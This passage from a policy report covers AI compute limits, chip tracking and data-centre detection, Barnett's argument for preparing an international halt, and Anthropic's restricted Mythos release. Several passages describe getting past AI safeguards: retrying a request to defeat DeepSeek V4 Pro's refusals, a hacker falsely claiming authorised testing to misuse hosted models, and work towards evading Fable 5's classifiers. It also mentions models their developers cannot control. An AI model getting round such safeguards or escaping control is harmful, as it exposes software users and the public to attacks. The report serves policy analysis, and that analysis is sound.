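Unlike the legal thresholds in the EU and the US states, these numbers are hard limits on training compute. A limit of 10^24 FLOP would have ruled out DeepSeek-V3 and even Olmo 3 32B. The training compute estimates for GPT-5 and Grok 4 are both below 10^27 FLOP.

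The proposed limits differ a thousandfold partly because they allow different margins for more efficient training methods. If efficiency triples each year, in a little over six years a developer will need only 10^24 FLOP to do what takes 10^27 today. If it grows tenfold each year, this will take three years. A high limit therefore has to be lowered sooner to keep prohibiting the same capabilities, while a low one prohibits much of today's ordinary research from the start.

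Two of the proposals also limit computing speed. Miotti and colleagues would ban clusters above 10^19 FLOP/s, about 10,000 H100s at peak speed, and Aguirre would ban those above 10^20. At 40% utilisation, a cluster at the lower speed limit would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, so the speed limit would restrict developers long before the limit on total compute did.

### Finding the chips

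Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement into three tasks: tracking new chips, monitoring known data centres and finding hidden ones. Tracking new chips is feasible for now because so few companies can make them. Monitoring known data centres remains possible as limits fall, since inspectors can check each site and, as a last resort, turn off its power. Finding hidden data centres fails first, because small ones look like ordinary buildings.

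Satellite images can reliably reveal data centres above about 10 megawatts, or 10,000 H100s. This figure comes from one test, in which image-recognition software found every site above that size but missed the only four below it. Intelligence agencies may be able to do better. But nobody was trying to hide the sites in the test, and Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden clusters of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

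| Cluster | Can satellites find it if nobody hides it? | Time for 10^24 FLOP | Time for 10^25 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100s | Usually | 3 days | 29 days |
| 1,000 H100s | Much less reliably | 29 days | 10 months |
| 100 H100s | Probably not | 10 months | 8 years |

Completing a training run of 10^27 FLOP in a year takes about 80,000 H100s, a cluster that would be difficult to hide. A cluster too small to find reliably from space could break a limit of 10^24 FLOP in a month. The stricter limit would prevent more training runs but be much harder to verify.

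Counting chips gives another check. Of 20.2 million advanced AI chips worldwide, Epoch AI traced 15.7 million to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten think investigators could trace many of the rest, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. If these are about as fast as H100s, 1% of them could complete a 10^25 FLOP training run in a month.

Training spread over many small sites would weaken all of these controls. Meters inside the chips could help by counting operations wherever the chips were, but no usable version exists yet. Ansari cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to develop them, and another four years to deploy them widely. If efficiency tripled every year, the compute needed for a given capability would fall at least 400-fold over those five and a half to eight years. Ansari concludes that the mechanisms a treaty would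 need most are the least mature.

### Barnett's closing window

In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) asks whether governments could still restrain AI development if they later decided it was too dangerous. Barnett works at MIRI and takes seriously the possibility of human extinction from advanced AI. The paper starts from the agreement drafted by Scher and colleagues, under which countries would prohibit training above a compute limit, move large clusters into monitored data centres, track new chips and inspect one another.

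Barnett argues that governments must prevent anyone from training a dangerous model, because containing it afterwards is much harder. Training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs, while running it takes only a few. Once the model exists, governments would therefore have to monitor every small cluster that could run it, not just a few large ones.

Deleting the model would not solve the problem either. The parameters of the largest open-weight models take up about a terabyte, which fits on an ordinary hard drive. Training normally leaves copies on many chips and saves more at intervals. A developer might delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. If the parameters became public, it could be impossible to stop people from running the model.

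Preventing training gets harder as methods improve. The legal limit has to fall to keep covering dangerous models, and monitoring has to extend to the smaller clusters that become able to train them. Barnett uses estimates that efficiency improves by a factor of 3 to 60 each year.

Suppose inspectors begin by monitoring every cluster of at least 1,000 H100s. If training becomes three times as efficient each year, then after two years they would have to monitor clusters as small as 110 H100s to prevent someone from training a model with the same capability. If it becomes ten times as efficient each year, they would have to monitor clusters as small as 10. Including smaller clusters adds many more sites. Koopmanschap and Barten cite estimates of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts worldwide, but 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts, the power used by about 100 H100s. Barnett thinks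 controlling AI through computing would probably become infeasible if a dangerous model could be trained on one consumer GPU.

For this reason, the regime would also restrict some research, mainly work that makes general-purpose AI more capable or otherwise undermines the limit on training. Barnett argues that governments would probably need such restrictions to restrain progress for more than a few months. Officials could track the relatively few researchers able to advance the frontier and interview them regularly about their work. The paper does not define exactly which research to restrict.

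For now, Barnett calls for tracking existing chips, keeping chip production concentrated, developing monitoring tools, requiring developers to report capabilities, and starting talks between the United States and China. These steps are meant to preserve the option of a halt without imposing one. Barnett favours acting early because nobody can predict when that option will disappear.

### Cost, intrusion and open science

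Some of these preparations would be expensive for small developers. Barnett suggests limiting small buyers' direct purchases of chips and encouraging them to rent from large cloud companies, which are easier to track. But long-term renting cost academics more than three times as much as buying in 2024, and most of those surveyed had no cloud budget. The policy would cut many of them off from training unless governments paid for access.

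A full international regime would be far more burdensome. If countries did not trust the monitoring equipment, they might have to turn their chips off and let foreign inspectors confirm that they were off, losing the use of existing AI models as well as new ones. Barnett accepts that this would make restraint much more burdensome and wants better monitoring so that safe uses could continue.

Intrusion is an even greater obstacle, because inspectors might need to see which programs a company runs or enter military data centres. Barnett points out that the United States and the Soviet Union accepted invasive inspections of nuclear sites under the START treaties despite deep mistrust. But those inspections covered a limited number of military sites, whereas Scher and colleagues' draft would monitor clusters as small as 16 H100s. A university department could afford a cluster that size, which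 is two standard servers and costs about $650,000 at 2026 asking prices.

The limits on research would harm open science most directly. Much of the public work that makes training cheaper also makes AI more capable. The Muon optimiser, for example, helps both students training small models and companies training very large ones. A ban on improving general capabilities could cover both uses. It could also hinder safety training, which often makes models more capable.

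Enforcement would be difficult even if governments accepted these drawbacks. Sanderson and colleagues want oversight to focus more on research into methods, but they note that monitoring or shaping this research raises serious political and practical problems. A published method cannot be withdrawn, and researchers could move to a country that refuses to take part. Barnett adds that interviews with researchers would achieve much less if AI systems did the research themselves, as they already do in part for nanochat.

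The case for tracking chips is stronger than the case for restricting research. Tracking would help enforce today's export controls even without a treaty, and if governments exempted small buyers, large ones would bear most of the cost. Restricting research would have immediate drawbacks, and its benefits would depend on nearly every country with capable researchers enforcing the restrictions.

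## What can governments do once a capability is cheap to reproduce?

As training gets cheaper, many developers can eventually reproduce most capabilities, but governments usually get some warning. Pilz and colleagues expect most dangerous capabilities, such as hacking or designing pathogens, to appear first in models from the developers that spend the most on compute. They want governments to build defences during what they call the critical period, between the discovery of such a capability and its spread to malicious or irresponsible users. Heim and Pilz, in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*, add that governments may sometimes need to lengthen this period by limiting access to compute.

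Governments may never get this warning for specialised models. AlphaFold, an early protein predictor from Google DeepMind, took only about 10^20 FLOP to train, roughly a thousandth of what GPT-3 took. At $3 per GPU-hour, that much compute costs about $210, so a small group could be the first to reach a dangerous capability in biology.

### How long is the preparation period?

If every group had to train its own model, those with smaller budgets would often have to wait years to reproduce a capability. Suppose a model with a dangerous capability costs $140 million to train today and a criminal group can spend $1 million. By the earlier formula for the delay between two budgets, the group could afford to train one after 3.3 years if the cost falls 4.5-fold a year, or after 1.8 years if it falls 15-fold.

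But the group can wait for a richer developer to catch up and publish its weights, which has recently taken about six to eight months. After that, the group pays only to run the model. Distillation helps the richer developer catch up sooner. Theft could end the wait immediately, and Pilz and colleagues name competitors, governments and major terrorist groups as possible thieves.

For hacking, the period seems to be getting shorter. AISI found that open-weight models lagged by four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its earlier tests. The best models are also improving faster. According to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, the length of hacking task they could complete alone had been doubling every 4.7 months, compared with an estimate of eight months made three months earlier. At the faster rate, defenders with a four-month lead can give the best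 closed model tasks about 1.8 times as long as an open-weight model can handle.

### Testing and warning before release

A developer may miss a dangerous ability in testing and discover it only after release, when malicious users can find it too. Testing a model thoroughly before release and sharing the results with the government therefore gives defenders more time to prepare.

The United States has a voluntary arrangement of this kind under Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026. The National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models are "covered frontier models". Developers can then give the government access for up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model. A draft had allowed up to 90 days, and some industry officials wanted 14, according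 to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), an analysis by the Washington lobbying firm BGR.

The order selects models by ability, not by training compute, so it can also cover cheap distilled models. But developers can refuse to take part, and the tests cover only hacking. Thirty days is enough time to test a model but not to repair the software it could attack.

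The order separately directed the Treasury to form a clearinghouse with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure to coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. It also directed the government's cybersecurity agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including the strongest models where appropriate.

### Mythos Preview: defenders first

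In April 2026, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview but decided not to release it to the public because of its hacking ability. Instead, it gave the model to organisations that maintain important software. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, an analysis by the think tank IAPS, describes this as differential access.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic announces Mythos Preview and gives it to about 50 organisations |
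| 2 June | Anthropic adds about 150 organisations |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards |
| 12 June | The US government bars foreign nationals from using Fable 5, and Anthropic suspends it for everyone |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns after the government lifts its order |
| Mid-August | The Chinese company Z.ai announces GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, and gives it to trusted partners first |
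| By 30 September | Anthropic reports that GLM-5.3 has hacking abilities in the same class as Mythos |

The first partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says the company offered participants up to $100 million of free use and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. The model found a 27-year-old flaw in the OpenBSD operating system and another in the video program FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it.

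By June the partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, or about 200 each. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) reports that the main difficulty is now checking, disclosing and patching flaws, rather than finding them. The programme had reached only about 200 organisations, although many others rely on their software. Anthropic thinks hundreds of thousands of organisations and researchers will probably need such tools.

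In the same update, on 2 June, Anthropic wrote that it had not yet developed safeguards strong enough for a general release. One week later, it released Fable 5 and said its safeguards were now strong enough. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) also notes how quickly the company changed its position.

Fable 5's main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about hacking, biology or chemistry and for attempts to distil the model. When they detect one, a weaker model answers instead. Anthropic reports that this happens in fewer than 5% of sessions. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours without finding a general way around the classifiers, though AISI made some progress towards one in a brief test. The partners received the same model without the hacking safeguards, under the name Mythos 5.

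Three days after the release, the government ordered that all foreign nationals be barred from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Amazon researchers had got Fable 5 to identify several software flaws and show how to exploit one of them. Anthropic could not check its users' nationality, so it turned both models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig, in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, calls the order an escalation in the use of export controls.

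The order seems to have done little to limit attackers. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the open-weight Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws and produce the same demonstration. Defenders could still use Mythos Preview but lost access to Mythos 5, for two weeks at some US organisations and longer elsewhere. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic accepts that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wants a transparent legal process based on technical evidence.

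### How large was the jump?

Most public information about Mythos Preview comes from the company that sells it, so independent assessments are important. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (June 2026) combines about fifteen hacking benchmarks into one index. It puts Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 about three months ahead.

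These benchmarks mostly measure how well a model can exploit a flaw, for example by finding an input that lets an attacker run code on someone else's machine. The evidence on how well models find flaws is weaker. At 21 notable organisations, the number of serious flaws recorded was 142% above the 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But the organisations were also searching much harder, with millions of dollars of free model use, and older models might have found many of the same flaws.

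Results from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, support this doubt. Its maintainers had already checked the code with other AI tools, and Mythos Preview found only one minor flaw and raised four false alarms. Epoch AI concludes that the model was a large advance in exploiting flaws, but that its advantage in finding them may be mainly that it raises fewer false alarms and better judges which flaws are serious.

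### What did the restriction achieve?

The restriction gave defenders a head start of roughly four to six months. Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 just over four months after Mythos Preview, and *Anthropic claims popular Chinese AI model has Mythos-class hacking abilities* (Ahmed, 2026) reported Anthropic's findings about it less than two months later. In June, Anthropic had expected many other companies to have such models within 6 to 12 months. Z.ai is only one company, but it had such a model sooner than that.

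Anthropic competes with Z.ai, which is a reason to be cautious about Anthropic's findings. Z.ai's own claim was somewhat weaker. According to *The Powerful Chinese Model Experts Warned About-and Waited for-Is Here* (2026), the company said GLM-5.3 was almost as good at coding and security tasks as the best publicly available models from Anthropic and OpenAI.

Nobody has published an estimate of how many attacks the head start prevented. The number of flaws found is a poor substitute, because a flaw stays dangerous until the software's maintainer writes a patch and users install it. The case shows that a company can voluntarily withhold a model and still make it useful to defenders, but a company with less money or more competitors might not do the same.

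In *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, Uren (2026) contends that efforts to keep dangerous models from bad actors cannot succeed. He wants governments to prepare for anyone being able to run a model like Mythos on a desktop computer, mainly by securing their own systems and those of companies. His best evidence is the case of a hacker with limited skills who broke into at least 14 companies using two older models, Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2. The hacker said he was doing authorised security tests, and the models flagged only ten violations in more than 1,000 sessions.

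Uren is probably right that restrictions cannot keep a hacking capability scarce for long. But a delay of a few months is still valuable if defenders use it to fix their systems, as he also wants them to.

### Deciding whether to publish weights

Publishing a model's weights immediately ends the preparation period for its capabilities and cannot be reversed. Pilz and colleagues want developers of advanced models to share weights only with responsible researchers, under controlled conditions.

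Safeguards like Fable 5's do not work on a downloaded model, because they depend on the developer controlling access. Training a model to refuse dangerous requests may not help much either. The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro sometimes refused to reverse-engineer software, but that trying again got past the refusal. Safeguards on hosted models can fail too, as Uren's hacker shows, but the developers of those models can at least close an account, study the logs and improve the safeguards.

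Open weights also help defenders. A company outside Anthropic's programme can use GLM-5.3 to scan its own code, often for much less than a closed model would cost. Outside researchers can also study the model in detail.

The decision to publish should therefore depend on what the model adds to those already available. Anthropic and several partners, including Amazon, Microsoft and Google, are drafting a scale for the severity of jailbreaks, which are ways around a model's safeguards. One criterion is how much a jailbreak lets a user do beyond what existing tools allow. By the same criterion, publishing another model as capable as GLM-5.2 would change little, while the first one at Mythos's level would change a lot. Giving such a model to trusted partners first, as Z.ai did, is a reasonable compromise if they have enough time to fix what they find.

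The US government has limited influence over decisions to publish models. Its June order does not authorise mandatory licences for doing so, and most of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Policy analysts quoted in *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) say China itself may become more restrictive.

### Safeguards outside AI

Governments can also make a capability harder to use, whoever has it. For example, a person who wants to make a pathogen needs materials and equipment as well as instructions. Pilz and colleagues suggest controlling laboratory equipment and screening orders for synthetic DNA, which could stop someone from making a pathogen even when the knowledge is widely available.

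Many laboratories order DNA from specialist companies instead of making it themselves. A company that screens its orders compares each requested sequence with those of known dangerous organisms and checks who the customer is. If it finds a match, it can ask for an explanation or refuse the order.

Cheaper training does not directly weaken this check, because it works the same way whether the customer's model cost $200 or $200 million. But a customer can go to a company that doesn't screen, so nearly all suppliers have to take part. A capable model might also design a harmful sequence that resembles nothing on the list, and the screening software would then have to predict what the sequence does.

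### Where defence may not keep up

Giving defenders early access to the best models suits software, because a patch can close a flaw for good and a model that finds flaws can often help write the patches. It suits biology less well. Pilz and colleagues point out that even a very capable protein model may not easily find a cure for a toxic agent that a weaker model helped design. Any cure would also need testing and manufacturing, which take much longer than installing a patch.

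General-purpose models are already becoming useful in this field. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 to predict how genetic changes would affect the assembly of the outer shell of a harmless virus used in gene therapy. Mythos 5 outperformed specialised protein models, although Anthropic had not explicitly trained it for the task. Shell assembly is the simplest viral trait to predict in this setting, so the result does not mean the model could design a dangerous virus. Still, Anthropic redirected most biology and chemistry questions from Fable 5 to a weaker model, which also affects legitimate researchers.

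Defensive tools can also be intrusive. A system that stops cyberattacks in real time may need access to sensitive networks and permission to act without human approval. Protecting people from manipulation by AI could require monitoring their private messages.

A model that its own developer cannot control is even harder to deal with, because using it for defence would be dangerous. The leading developers could agree to pause, but Pilz and colleagues expect this to work only while few others can train such a model. During a long pause, falling costs would allow more and more developers to train one.

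This is the main argument for restricting training itself. Pilz and colleagues want governments to prepare such restrictions in advance and use them if a capability strongly favours attackers or a model cannot be controlled. Barnett would go further and start preparing for an international halt now. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a brief on the *Meek Models* research, warns that limits on hardware may not be enough once small developers can train powerful models. It also raises the possibility of regulating data, algorithms and new research.

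The Mythos case gives little support for a ban on training. Defenders used the model to find 10,000 flaws. Without it, many would have remained for attackers to find later. The argument for a ban is stronger in biology, where a new model helps defenders less. But a limit on training would barely affect small specialised models. It would be more practical for large general-purpose models with biological skills, at least until they become cheap to train too.

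### The benefits of wider access

Governments also have to weigh any restriction against the benefits of cheap pretraining. Pilz and colleagues expect individuals and research groups to explore a wider range of uses than companies do, because their interests are broader.

One benefit is that outsiders can check results. Karpathy repeated a nanochat record seven times, for about $340 in chip time, and found that it was really a tie with GPT-2. Repeating the main phase of Olmo 3's training seven times would cost about $20 million. Independent teams can also rebuild systems that companies keep to themselves, as academics nearly did with AlphaFold 2. Other scientists can then adapt the rebuilt systems to their own questions.

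Cheap training also makes it possible to serve languages that large companies neglect. Training a model with a billion parameters on 10 billion tokens takes about 6 × 10^19 FLOP, which costs roughly $130 at $3 per GPU-hour. For many languages, finding that much text is harder than paying for the computation. Speech models such as wav2vec 2.0 need few transcripts, but wav2vec 2.0 learned from far more recorded speech than most small languages have.

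Public computing programmes can support this kind of work without giving everyone the means to train a frontier model. If the whole $35 million award for running the permanent National AI Research Resource were spent on chip time at $3 an hour, it would buy 11.7 million GPU-hours. Split among about 900 teams, the number the pilot supported, that would give each team about 13,000 GPU-hours. This is enough to train Pythia-1B ten times, but only about 1% of what Olmo 3's main phase used.

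The number of teams a public computing programme supports measures access but not whether the teams produce useful results. Access can remain as uneven as it was on earlier national systems, so a programme meant to help less research-intensive universities may have to reserve computing time for them. Public programmes can also ask applicants what they plan to train before granting time, which lets them review a risky biological model that is far too small to fall under any compute threshold.
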